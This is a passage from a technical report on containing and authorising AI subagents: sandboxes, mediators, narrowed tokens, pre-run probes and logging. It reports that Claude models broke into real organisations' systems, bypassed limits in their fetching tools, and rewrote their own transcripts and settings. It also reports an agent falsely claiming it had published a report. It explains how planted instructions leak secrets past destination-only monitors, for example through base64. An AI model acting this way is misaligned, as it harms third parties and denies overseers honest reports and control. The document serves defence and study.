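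| Guard | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| The same with a line check | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

With the strict sandbox alone, no attack caused harm, but every ordinary task that needed the network failed. The mediator allowed all of these uploads to succeed, but it also let secrets out. In the larger set, the guard alone let through four leaks and two changes to protected files. Adding the sandbox and the mediator prevented the file changes, but four leaks still occurred.

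These percentages are a poor guide to other systems. At least half of the attack runs caused no harm even without a defence, and the attacks did not adapt to the defences. The researchers calculate that zero harmful runs out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and zero out of 36 with a rate of up to about 8%. But the basic weakness does not depend on the model. If the guard and mediator check only where a report is going, they must treat it the same way whether or not it contains a secret.

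### What it costs to check the content

The line check blocked both leaks in the smaller set without stopping any ordinary upload. The two leaks it missed in the larger set came from the same task. The sensitive file had a line with a name, an equals sign and the secret value, and the agent sent only the value, so the upload contained no complete line from the file.

The line check also fails when data is encoded. In a further study of 72 runs, it missed both attacks in which planted text requested a copy of the sensitive file in base64, a standard way of rewriting data in a different set of characters. The researchers' own detector initially missed three encoded leaks in the configurations without a sandbox, so a count of zero may mean that leaks went undetected.

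Singh and Srinivasa then tried stricter rules on the same encoded attack and on a matching ordinary task that required the agent to upload an encoded copy of a public file. The table combines results from several small experiments.

| What the mediator permits | Attack runs that delivered the secret | Ordinary runs that delivered the report |
|---|---|---|
| Anything to the approved service | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
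| Nothing after the agent has read a sensitive file | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Only four exact messages | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Only the public message, in several formats | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Blocking uploads after a sensitive read addresses a pattern that *Authorization Architectures* also warns about, in which an agent reads a private file and then sends an email, and each step is allowed on its own. But the rule also blocked the ordinary task, because that task involved reading the sensitive file.

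The exact-message rule failed for a more trivial reason. The instructions showed a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n, and the agent copied those two characters, but the rule required a real line break. Accepting both forms solved the problem. Neither rule would help with a report whose wording changes daily, because both accept only messages whose content the operator set in advance.

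After each of the four refusals under the exact-message rule, the agent claimed that it had published the report. In a delegation chain, an orchestrator could accept that claim and continue. A mediator should therefore report refusals directly to the harness.

The researchers also tested SafeAgents, an existing scanner that passes doubtful cases to a language model judge. With a mediator in place, the encoded secret still got out in both runs because the scanner flagged nothing as suspicious and so never called the judge. In other runs the judge received 18 calls, but on 12 of them it reached its 256-token limit before answering, and the system blocked those calls. Blocking them is safer than letting them through, but it could also stop legitimate work if the judge were equally unreliable on legitimate calls.

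### Blocking, checking or offering one function

An operator who finds that a permitted channel can carry something harmful has roughly these options:

| Option | What can still go wrong | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block the channel | Nothing through that channel | All work that needs it |
| Check what passes through | Anything the check does not recognise | Legitimate messages in unexpected forms |
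| Permit one function of the service | Misuse of that function | Somebody has to build and maintain the restriction |

Blocking is best when the task does not need the channel, as with Replit's agent, which did not need write access to live data. Checks work better when they accept fewer different messages. If a channel accepts N different messages, each one sent can carry at most log₂ N bits of hidden information, not counting its timing. A free-text summary could contain an entire 128-bit key. The rule with four exact messages allows 2 bits per message, so leaking the same key would take 64 messages. Limiting how many messages the agent can send is therefore useful even with a strict format.

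If a mediator accepts the same message in several formats, it restores some of this capacity, because the choice of format can carry information. The mediator can prevent this by converting every accepted message to one standard form before sending it.

Permitting only one function is often the best compromise when a task needs just a small part of a service. The record checker in the billing chain, for example, needs one invoice total, so a tool server could offer only that lookup. The tool would take no search text from the subagent and return only a number.

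The connection to the model provider needs the same treatment, but it is easy to overlook because every agent in the chain has it. CoSAI describes tests of nine leading models in a restricted sandbox. Some agents that had already bypassed one of the sandbox's filters reached the internet through the model provider's web search or page-fetching features. In the billing chain, the report reader can reach only the model provider, but these features would still let it send data out. The proxy should allow plain model calls and refuse requests that make the provider fetch something. Cowork's proxy blocks the request headers that would enable this.

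The test repairer is the hardest case because a bug fix can be almost any text. No fixed format can rule out a secret hidden in the code, and blocking the push would prevent the agent from delivering the fix. The best protection is to keep secrets and customer data out of its sandbox. Pushing to a separate branch and having a person review the change would also help, though everyone with access to the repository may already be able to see a leaked secret before the review.

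### Whether these are failures of the sandbox

CoSAI argues that the gym case was a failure of authority, not containment, because the agent didn't escape from anything. The same argument could apply to Cowork, where Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly".

This is right about isolation in the narrow sense. Moving any of these agents from a container to a microVM would have changed nothing, so an operator who responds to such an incident by strengthening the virtual machine is fixing the wrong problem.

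But choosing which channels a sandbox opens, and how much of each service they expose, is as much a part of its design as choosing which addresses to block. CoSAI's own advice on sandboxing supports this view, because it recommends treating every permitted channel as a possible way out and checking whose resource an action affects. Anthropic also writes that its custom proxy was the piece that failed in Cowork. Its two statements can both be true only if the proxy is not part of the sandbox, but the proxy enforces the sandbox's network limits.

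Anthropic changed what Cowork's proxy lets through, and Replit removed its agent's write access to production. Both companies fixed the problem by changing the agent's environment, without relying on the model to behave better.

The objection is strongest for the gym. The gym has the record of who owns each booking, and a customer's sandbox can't fix the gym's software. A customer could give an agent a narrow booking tool instead of the whole interface, but somebody would have to write one for every service the agent uses. That is reasonable for a company whose agents use a handful of services. A personal assistant may use hundreds, so its user mostly has to rely on each service to check who is making a request.

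## Narrowing the credential at each delegation

A service can check a request only against the credential that comes with it. If the test repairer's token opens 12 repositories, the code host will accept a push to any of them. The remedy is *attenuation*, which means passing on a credential that permits less than the original. For a subagent b that a parent a starts for a task t, the rule is:

Authority(b) ⊆ Authority(a) ∩ Needs(t)

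A subagent should receive only the rights that its parent holds and its task needs. Otherwise, an orchestrator that may only read could start a subagent that can write, or every subagent could receive all of its parent's rights. If the task needs a right the parent lacks, the subagent doesn't receive it, and the request has to go back to somebody who has that right.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommend limiting permissions to the task at hand. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes narrowing at each step only as an intuition that a few early sources share. Nobody has settled how to write down a task's scope so that machines can enforce it and users can understand it.

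### An identity and a token for each subagent

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (March 2026) gives the most complete instructions. It recommends giving each running agent its own identity, so that a service can tell the test repairer from the report reader and log their actions separately. The paper also allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share one account. The service then can't tell them apart, so a shared account suits only subagents that need the same rights.

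The next step is to exchange tokens. OAuth 2.0 is a common standard for letting a program use somebody's account without their password. An *authorization server* issues the program a token that the service accepts. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard also known as RFC 8693, defines how a program can use one token to obtain another. In the billing chain, the exchange could work like this:

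1. The launcher sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which identifies the user, and an *actor token*, which identifies the test repairer.
2. It names the service where the test repairer will use the new token, and the scope it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens against its policy. The user's token may include a `may_act` entry naming who may act for the user.
4. The server issues a new token that names both the user and the test repairer.

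The contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "sub": "user@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-repairer-7",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator-2" }
  },
  "aud": "https://code.internal",
  "scope": "push:billing",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

Here `sub` is the user, the outer `act` is the agent now acting, and the inner `act` is the agent before it in the chain. The other entries give the service, the scope and the expiry time. If the launcher left out the actor token, the test repairer would be *impersonating* the user, and the code host could not distinguish it from the user.

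A launcher that lists several services and several scopes in one token request is requesting every scope at every service. If it needs to read from one service and write to another, it should therefore request two tokens. The standard treats the inner `act` entries as information only, so services must ignore them when deciding on access. A code host that follows the standard cannot refuse a push on the grounds that an untrusted agent appears earlier in the chain.

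RFC 8693 does not guarantee that the new token is narrower. That depends on the server's policy, so operators should test what their own authorization server does when a subagent asks for more than its parent has. Two proposed additions from 2026 describe further gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that existing standards have no consistent way to represent agents acting for users. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) says that there are no common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors over several exchanges.

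Many deployments skip the exchange and send the user's own token down the chain. In an April blog post, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) calls this the most common mistake it sees in production systems that connect agents to tool servers. Anything that receives the token can impersonate the user.

The rules for a narrow token can cover details that a sandbox cannot check, such as the size of a refund. In one of the Coalition for Secure AI's examples, a payment service accepts a payment only if an invoice agent is acting for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70.

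### Lifetime, depth and revocation

The coalition recommends that delegated tokens last seconds to minutes. The test repairer may work for 20 minutes, but it needs its token only for the push, so the launcher can wait until then to request one.

A chain also needs a maximum depth. In *AGENTCAP*, an authorization layer that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) describe, each token covers one action on one resource. If a parent's token for action a on resource r allows b calls, expires at time e and permits d further delegations, a child's token must satisfy:

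a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Because d falls at every step, a token with d = 3 can pass through at most three more delegations. But these conditions apply to each child separately, so a parent with 10 calls could give 10 to each of three children, for a total of 30, unless the system also counts calls across the chain.

When an operator revokes a token, every token derived from it should stop working too. RFC 8693 does not provide this, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Revoking the orchestrator's token may therefore leave the test repairer's token working. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a subagent can also continue after its parent has changed the plan.

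AGENTCAP's gateway solves this by checking every token in the chain on each call. If a token is revoked T seconds before it expires and the revocation takes ε seconds to reach the service, the subagent can keep using the token for at most min(ε, T) seconds. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time accepts a revoked token until it expires, so the limit there is T. This is a good reason to keep token lifetimes short even with a revocation system.

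Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that lets a subagent working for two parents keep its access as long as one independent chain of authorization remains valid.

### When a service cannot express the narrower right

Some services offer both broad and narrow credentials. On GitHub, a classic personal access token with the `repo` scope lets an agent use roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, on all of the user's repositories (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*). A GitHub App (a registered integration with its own permissions) can instead issue a token that expires after an hour and works only on named repositories. To end access sooner, an operator has to revoke the token or put a proxy in front of GitHub.

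If a service has no suitable token, the operator has a few options:

- Put a credential broker or a narrow tool server in front of the service. The service would still accept more than the subagent should do, so the sandbox must block every other route to it.
- Create a separate account with access to one project only. This works even with services that have no notion of scope.
- Require a person's approval for each use.
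- Leave that step out of the delegation and have a person or a small fixed program do it.

A separate account is often the best choice for work that recurs. It takes some administration, but the service itself then enforces the limit.

### The billing test in numbers

The table shows how many remote changes the test repairer could make with credentials for 12 repositories and 3 databases, counting one change per target. It assumes that the broker refuses the subagent's requests once the run ends and that the operator then erases the sandbox.

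| Setup | Possible during the run | Possible after the run | Can it push the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in an open environment | 15 | 15, until someone revokes them | Yes |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 | 0 | No |
| Broker with the full tokens | 15 | 0 | Yes |
| Broker, only the code host allowed | 12 | 0 | Yes |
| Broker with a credential for one repository | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The broker removes the risk after the run but not during it. The network rule blocks access to the 3 databases, and only the narrower credential blocks access to the other 11 repositories. A broker rule that checks the repository would also leave just 1 accessible, but with the narrower credential, the code host rejects requests for the others even if the broker wrongly allows them.

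In every row the subagent can still damage its local workspace, and the one change left in the last row could still be a bad fix.

### What current frameworks leave out

Few agent frameworks do any of this by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) lists eight requirements for a system that should stay safe even if an attacker fully controls the model. It compares them with the defaults of three agent frameworks and with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers.

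| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Narrow authority at each delegation | No | No |
| Tie each credential to its holder | No | Partly |
| Use short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly |
| Make revocation reach every checkpoint | No | Partly |
| Keep a complete log that reveals tampering | No | No |
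| Make access decisions outside the model | No | Partly |

The evidence varies in strength. Dantuluri and Sundi ran attacks only on LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. Another table in the paper rates MCP differently on key replacement, revocation and logging, so those three entries are doubtful. Both tables show that MCP does not narrow authority between agents. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so these gaps are for developers to fill.

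Dantuluri and Sundi also built a small broker that issues a narrower token at each delegation and ties it to the receiving agent's identity. In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked subagent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The 1.5 mostly reflects how small the researchers made the tasks, but more usefully, it does not grow with the size of the company's systems. A stolen token still worked if the thief could also present the victim's identity. The researchers work for a company that sells a product of this kind, and they did not test the broker with a live model.

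### The Agentic Principal Chain

Even narrow permissions can be harmful in combination, as when an agent reads a private file and then emails it. *Bounded Agents*, from August 2026, addresses this with the Agentic Principal Chain, a design that records what the whole chain has already done.

The scope of each agent has four parts, (R, A, D, X): the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it must not complete. The first three narrow at each delegation by the formula given earlier, while the forbidden combinations of parent and role add up. Before every action, a program outside the model makes six checks:

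1. **Identity.** The agent has a verified place in the chain.
2. **Scope.** The action is within (R, A, D), does not complete a forbidden combination, and stays within budgets for things such as depth and irreversible effects.
3. **Context.** The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, which prevents reuse of an old request.
4. **Approval.** An action with a high impact score has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
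5. **Evidence.** The log is available. If it is not, the system refuses the action.
6. **Intent.** The action fits a description of the task written before the session began.

The rule against a forbidden pair of steps applies in either order, and the record covers the whole session. Order matters for longer patterns. For example, an agent might read a secret, write it to a shared file and then send that file to a colleague. Even if no two of these steps are a forbidden pair, the system can forbid the sequence.

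This could stop the billing chain from working. If an operator forbids reading customer data and pushing code in the same session, the report reader's work would block the test repairer's push. The operator can exempt the pair in the task description, but then loses the protection. Parkinson and colleagues, whose design has a similar rule, suggest a trusted step that passes cleaned data to a separate session. The report reader's fixed format of a test name, a file and a line number would suit that step well.

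The paper proves two theorems. The first concerns the blast radius, which it defines as the resources in an agent's scope that the remaining damage budget still covers. It proves that this set never grows along the chain:

BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁)

The proof assumes that scopes never widen, that each agent inherits the budget its parent has already used, and that every agent's resources carry the same damage scores. The theorem allows the blast radius to stay the same, so a test repairer that inherits all 12 repositories would satisfy it.

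According to the second theorem, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. The system refuses the second action of a forbidden pair because the first is already on record. This assumes that every forbidden outcome requires a pair on the list of forbidden pairs, that the list stays fixed during the session, and that the system checks actions one at a time. Without the last condition, two subagents could each take one action of a forbidden pair at the same moment.

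The evaluation covers 3,154 instances, though the two AgentDojo sets overlap. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench are collections of attacks on agents that use tools.

| Test | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains of 2 to 8 steps | 99 | All outcomes as expected |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Successful data theft fell from 100% to 0%, direct harm from 100% to 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | Successful attacks fell from 100% to 15% |
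| AgentDojo with a hijacked agent | 609 | Data theft fell from 75–100% to 0%, destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%, manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1% |
| AgentDojo, completion of the user's task | 949 | 13.9 percentage points lower, or 8.6 with simulated human approval |
| Attacks designed for the paper | 43 | 23 of 24 prohibited attempts blocked |

The InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench tests ran no model and only checked whether the rules would allow the attacker's action, which is why the undefended rate is 100%. For the hijacked agent, the test inserted the attacker's action after the first legitimate one.

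These results support checking combinations, provided the list is complete. Removing one pair from the list raised successful data theft in InjecAgent from 0% to 39.9%. The 60.4% for direct harm also matters, because these attacks needed only one action that was within scope. In the 43 designed cases, the one attack that got through read the data in one session and sent it in another.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AGENTCAP addresses some of those single-action attacks by checking where an important value came from. For example, it blocks a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. With GPT-5.4, no attack in AgentDojo or InjecAgent succeeded, but each condition had only one run, and the result depends on somebody correctly labelling which sources to trust.

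### DelegateGuard and leaks it cannot stop

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, October 2026) focuses on where data may go. Each subagent has a grant that names its holder, the purpose, the labels of the data it may move, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times it may delegate. A child's grant can only narrow these, and cancelling a grant cancels every grant derived from it.

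The researchers tested the defence in five office workflows with planted instructions, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the defence and 9 of 45 with it. All 45 ordinary runs finished their task. The 9 leaks all occurred in code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read.

A proof explains why these leaks remained. It applies to a monitor whose decisions depend on the actor, purpose, operation, data labels, destination and whether the grant is still active, but not on the message's content or length.

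1. Take a permitted destination that an attacker can read.
2. The monitor allows some harmless message to go there.
3. Replace the text of that message with a secret and leave everything else the same.
4. The monitor sees no difference, so it allows the secret through, and the attacker reads it.

No amount of narrowing can overcome this while the destination is both permitted and readable by outsiders. This explains in general terms why the mediator that checked only destinations in the earlier experiment let secrets out. An operator has to inspect the content, keep the secret from the agent, or choose a destination that outsiders cannot read. When Tran-Truong and colleagues treated every permitted destination as internal, DelegateGuard's leaks fell to zero.

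A monitor that inspected content and blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak, but it allowed only 20% of the ordinary tasks to be completed, because most of them legitimately involved sending confidential data to the user or an internal system.

In a version with scripted agents, a plain list of permitted destinations had the same leak rate as DelegateGuard, 0.20. But with its grants, DelegateGuard stopped all 10 attempts to act after cancellation or to send the wrong data to a permitted destination, while the list, which cannot detect such attacks, stopped none. DelegateGuard depends on the first grant being right. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to that grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

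### When nobody knows the needs in advance

One objection is that nobody can list all of a task's needs at the start, which is also a problem for sandbox limits. South (2025) writes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation report, that setting permissions for flexible agents in advance conflicts with least privilege, the principle of granting only what a job requires.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how well a program can predict which permissions a task needs. A small language model read the description of a task at an invented company and chose from 15 permissions. It withheld a necessary permission in 21% of 100 test tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions, and adding the model's predictions raised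 this to 84.4%. The higher figure overstates the benefit because it includes permissions removed by mistake. No setting of the model met Noyan's target of withholding a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks.

So prediction can remove much of the excess, but a subagent also needs a way to ask for more. Parkinson and colleagues propose a small permanent *baseline* of permissions, and an *envelope* that the owner sets in advance. Within the envelope, an agent can obtain extra permissions for a limited time. These use up a budget at the rate

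ρ = s × Σ hw, with s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The sum covers every extra permission the agent holds. Each permission's weight w depends on its power, such as 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and h rises with repeated requests. The fraction φ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel. In this example, s is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses the third regardless of the budget. Subagents share their parent's budget, so an agent cannot get more by delegating.

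In a simulated example, an agent fixing a build read the code first and held write access for 6 minutes instead of 20. Nobody has tested whether real models would respond to such costs. The time limits and the budget would still constrain models that ignored the costs, as long as every credential passes through the system.

The objection therefore applies more to a fixed list than to narrowing itself. If the billing fix needs a change in a shared library, the test repairer can request access to one more repository. The orchestrator should not decide on the request alone if its own authority does not cover that repository. Whoever decides should see the task and the requested right as the issuing system recorded them, because an attacker may have influenced the agent's explanation.

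### The agent's identity or the user's

It is still unclear whether an agent should act under its own identity or the user's. Using the user's identity is easy because services already have permissions set for each user, but their logs cannot show whether the user or the agent acted. An agent with its own identity can work while the user is away, and an operator can cancel its access without locking the user out. But if the agent has broader rights than the user, it may become a confused deputy, carrying out actions for the user that the user is not allowed to take.

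A token that names both can avoid this if the service requires both to have permission:

Allowed = Authority(user) ∩ Authority(agent)

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this for agents acting on a user's behalf, with a separate set of basic rights for the agent itself. The difficulty comes when one agent does both kinds of work, as South expects many to do. If the agent can choose an identity for each request, it can use whichever has the necessary right, and the intersection becomes a union:

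Allowed = Authority(user) ∪ Authority(agent)

The program that issues the credentials should therefore fix the identity when the task starts. For the billing test, a token that names both the user and the test repairer is better, because a user started the task and the code host's log should show who made the change.

An agent that works for a whole team is harder to fit into this scheme because the team's members may have different rights. Limiting the agent to the permissions all members share could leave it unable to work, while giving it every member's permissions would let people use each other's access. South found no widely used protocol for agents shared by a team.

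## Testing the boundary, watching it and stopping a subagent

All the limits described so far depend on the sandbox, the proxy and the broker enforcing what the operator wrote. A mistake in a list of permitted hosts can leave a sandbox open without causing an error message, and the subagent may appear to work normally until it uses the gap. An operator should therefore test the boundary before each run, watch it during the run, and have a way to stop the subagent without its cooperation.

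### Probes before a run

A *probe* is a small, harmless program that tries something from inside the sandbox and records whether it worked. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, built a suite of probes for a benchmark in which coding agents work under security restrictions. The suite runs in every new sandbox before the agent starts:

- *Direct probes* try each forbidden operation, such as writing to a system folder, and should fail.
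- *Adversarial probes* try to get around the restrictions by less obvious routes, for example from a child process, or by connecting to a numerical address instead of a hostname. These should fail too.
- *Enablement probes* try permitted operations and should succeed. Without them, a sandbox whose network was simply broken would pass every network test.

If a required probe gives the wrong result, the system discards the sandbox and starts a new one. It also does not run the agent unless it can apply every restriction, which engineers call *failing closed*. By default, Claude Code instead shows a warning and continues without the sandbox.

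For the test repairer in the billing chain, the probes might be:

| What the probe tries from inside the sandbox | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Read a marker file in the home folder with a shell command | Fails |
| Read the same file with the agent's built-in file tool | Fails |
| Connect to a database, by name and by numerical address | Fails |
| Fetch a web page through the model provider | Fails |
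| Push to an empty decoy repository through the broker | Fails |
| Use the record checker's invoice lookup | Fails |
| Change the sandbox settings from a program that the test runner starts | Fails |
| Install a package, run the billing tests, push an empty change to the task's branch | Succeeds |

The operator should also make each forbidden attempt from somewhere it ought to work. Otherwise a probe might fail only because the database was down, and the operator could mistake that for the boundary working.

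Fixed probes find only the weaknesses their author thought of. Anthropic therefore asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to have the model look for weaknesses, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape. The test should run under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model should be told to stop and report if it gets out. This is too slow and risky to repeat before every billing fix, but it makes sense for a new sandbox design.

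Anthropic also recommends checking that the task is possible, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it. If the billing test needs a package that the registry doesn't have, the operator should find that out before starting the test repairer.

### What the restrictions cost

Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 model-harness pairings on 89 command-line tasks, running each task three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the open level, agents had administrator rights and unlimited network access. The middle level took away the administrator rights. The strictest level also made most of the file system read-only and limited network access to a fixed set of hosts, most of them from a standard list of 205 domains for developers.

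Seven tasks became impossible at the strictest level. The results for the other 82 were:

| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Losing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points of lost success. The other restrictions together lowered success by only another 1.8 points, which suggests that a list of permitted hosts need not make agents useless. Results varied more between individual pairings. Across all 89 tasks, their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 points, and their costs rose by 16% to 167%.

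Agents seldom gave up when they hit a restriction. On two tasks the researchers examined closely, almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code because the usual route was blocked. This persistence is useful when the workaround is legitimate, but it can also lead a subagent to exceed its authority.

An operator can largely predict how much a sandbox will lower agents' success rate. Under the strictest level, the rate barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%) on tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked, but fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks where only a different solution worked. Replaying an old billing fix inside the sandbox is therefore an easy and informative way to test whether the sandbox still allows legitimate work.

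The experiment measured the drawbacks of restrictions, not how well they stop attacks. Even the strictest level of restriction left files readable, so it would not have protected a key stored on the same machine.

### A permission rule that switched off the sandbox

Testing each protection separately can miss a fault in how they work together. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compared the commands that the permission checkers in eight coding-agent products allowed with what those commands did. In one product, a command that matched an "allow" rule ran without the operating-system sandbox, even if the user had chosen a read-only sandbox.

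Without allow rules, the sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 116 cases in Li's three sets of tests. With a set of allow rules for ordinary inspection commands, the checker approved 61 of the same 116, so those commands would run unconfined. In ten live trials with two real models, the forbidden effect occurred every time.

An operator could easily cause this by accident, because adding a rule for a harmless-looking command is a normal way to avoid approval prompts. The checkers are also too weak to replace a sandbox. In 55 tests, each of the eight approved between 9 and 47 commands that appear only to read files but can write files or start other programs.

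Li concludes that permission to run a command should never loosen the sandbox around it. Until products guarantee this, the probes should run with the same rules, settings, tool servers and software version as the real task, and some probes should match an allow rule. An operator should repeat the probes after any change, including one that widens a subagent's access during a run.

### Boundaries left open by mistake

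After OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. The three incidents mentioned at the start, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, came from six of these runs.

The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner, so Claude did not have to break out of anything to get online. The models had been told in the prompt that they had no access. Anthropic writes that checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

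Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first review missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The same partner had built the evaluation involved, and a misconfiguration had again left it connected to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other incident of similar or worse severity.

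The earliest incident happened about six months before anyone noticed that such an environment was open. Trial runs would probably not have revealed it. Incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, and at that rate 500 trial runs would have had about a 2% chance of including one. Many of the reviewed runs may have had no open connection, in which case the rate was higher among those that did. A probe that tried to contact an outside address would have found an open path without waiting for a model to misuse it.

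Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants cybersecurity evaluations, by default, to have no outside connection except to the model, and to keep the API keys outside the sandbox. It also wants testers to verify this setup before each evaluation. It recommends writing limits in prompts as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a model that believes a false claim may mistake a real system for part of the exercise.

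These four incidents, and the internal misconfigurations described at the start, suggest that open paths are a more common problem than broken sandboxes, at least at Anthropic. They do not give a general rate, because all four incidents involved one partner and few companies have published a search of this size.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some later, milder cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its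 internal evaluations. A subagent that needs the web can't work without that access, so the limits in its fetching tool also need adversarial probes.

### What to log, and where

A sandbox that blocks an action without recording it gives the operator no warning. CoSAI recommends alerts for refused operations, refusals by the credential broker, and any attempt to change the sandbox's configuration.

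Refusals are too common for a person to investigate each one. Under the strictest level in *Permission Denied*, 675 of 2,051 runs with complete records (33%) hit at least one block, although nobody was attacking the agents. Runs that hit a network block did so 10.5 times on average. A better approach is to log every refusal and react only to those that ordinary work rarely causes:

| Event | Reaction |
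|---|---|
| Blocked download of a package | Log it, and alert someone if it keeps happening |
| Request to the broker for another subagent's operation | Alert someone |
| Attempt to reach a cloud metadata service or a container control socket | Suspend the subagent and alert someone |
| Attempt to change the sandbox's configuration | Suspend the subagent and alert someone |
| Accepted push, lookup or payment | Log the caller, the target and the result |

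The log needs to include accepted operations because an agent can do harm through a permitted channel without triggering a refusal. Anthropic points out that if a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out through such a channel, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. That entry may not raise an alarm, but the operator can use it later to find what needs repair.

An agent's own transcript is a poor place for these records. When Li and colleagues ran three coding agents in the mode that bypasses approval, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts, and all three could edit their own settings files. The proxy, the broker and the launcher should therefore write the log where no sandboxed process can access it.

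CoSAI also recommends making changes to the log detectable. One method links the entries through a hash function H:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, and hᵢ is a fingerprint that depends on that entry and all earlier ones. If somebody alters an old entry, every later fingerprint changes. The operator has to keep a recent fingerprint outside the log, because an intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint in it.

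A monitor can also act on what it finds. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of monitor can catch behaviour that no fixed rule describes, but it may read text that the agent controls. Errors can also delay its response. When Li and colleagues fed errors to the monitoring models in two products, both blocked the action in every test, but only after one to three minutes.

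For the clearest warning signs, a fixed rule that suspends the subagent is faster than waiting for a person and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Suppose a subagent sends 30 requests a minute. If a person takes ten minutes to respond, it will send another 300.

### What a virtual machine hides

Many companies install *endpoint detection and response* software on their employees' computers. It records which programs start and what they do, and flags suspicious activity. Programs in a virtual machine send requests to that machine's own kernel, so security software on the host can observe only the program that runs the virtual machine.

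Companies evaluating Cowork raised this problem with Anthropic. Their administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

A container isolates the agent less well, though it gives the host a better view of the agent because it shares the host's kernel. Even so, CoSAI's *When the Bots Run the Incident Response* (2026) notes that monitoring tools register a container starting, but not the instructions the agent inside has received or what it is about to do.

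Weakening the isolation is therefore a poor solution. The proxy and the broker already handle every request that leaves the virtual machine, so they can report each one as it happens. A small program inside the machine can send out a record of processes and file changes. A subagent that took over the machine could falsify or stop that record, so the operator should treat a sudden stop as a warning and trust the proxy's and broker's records if they disagree with it.

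### The order of response

When a subagent has exceeded its authority, the order of the response matters:

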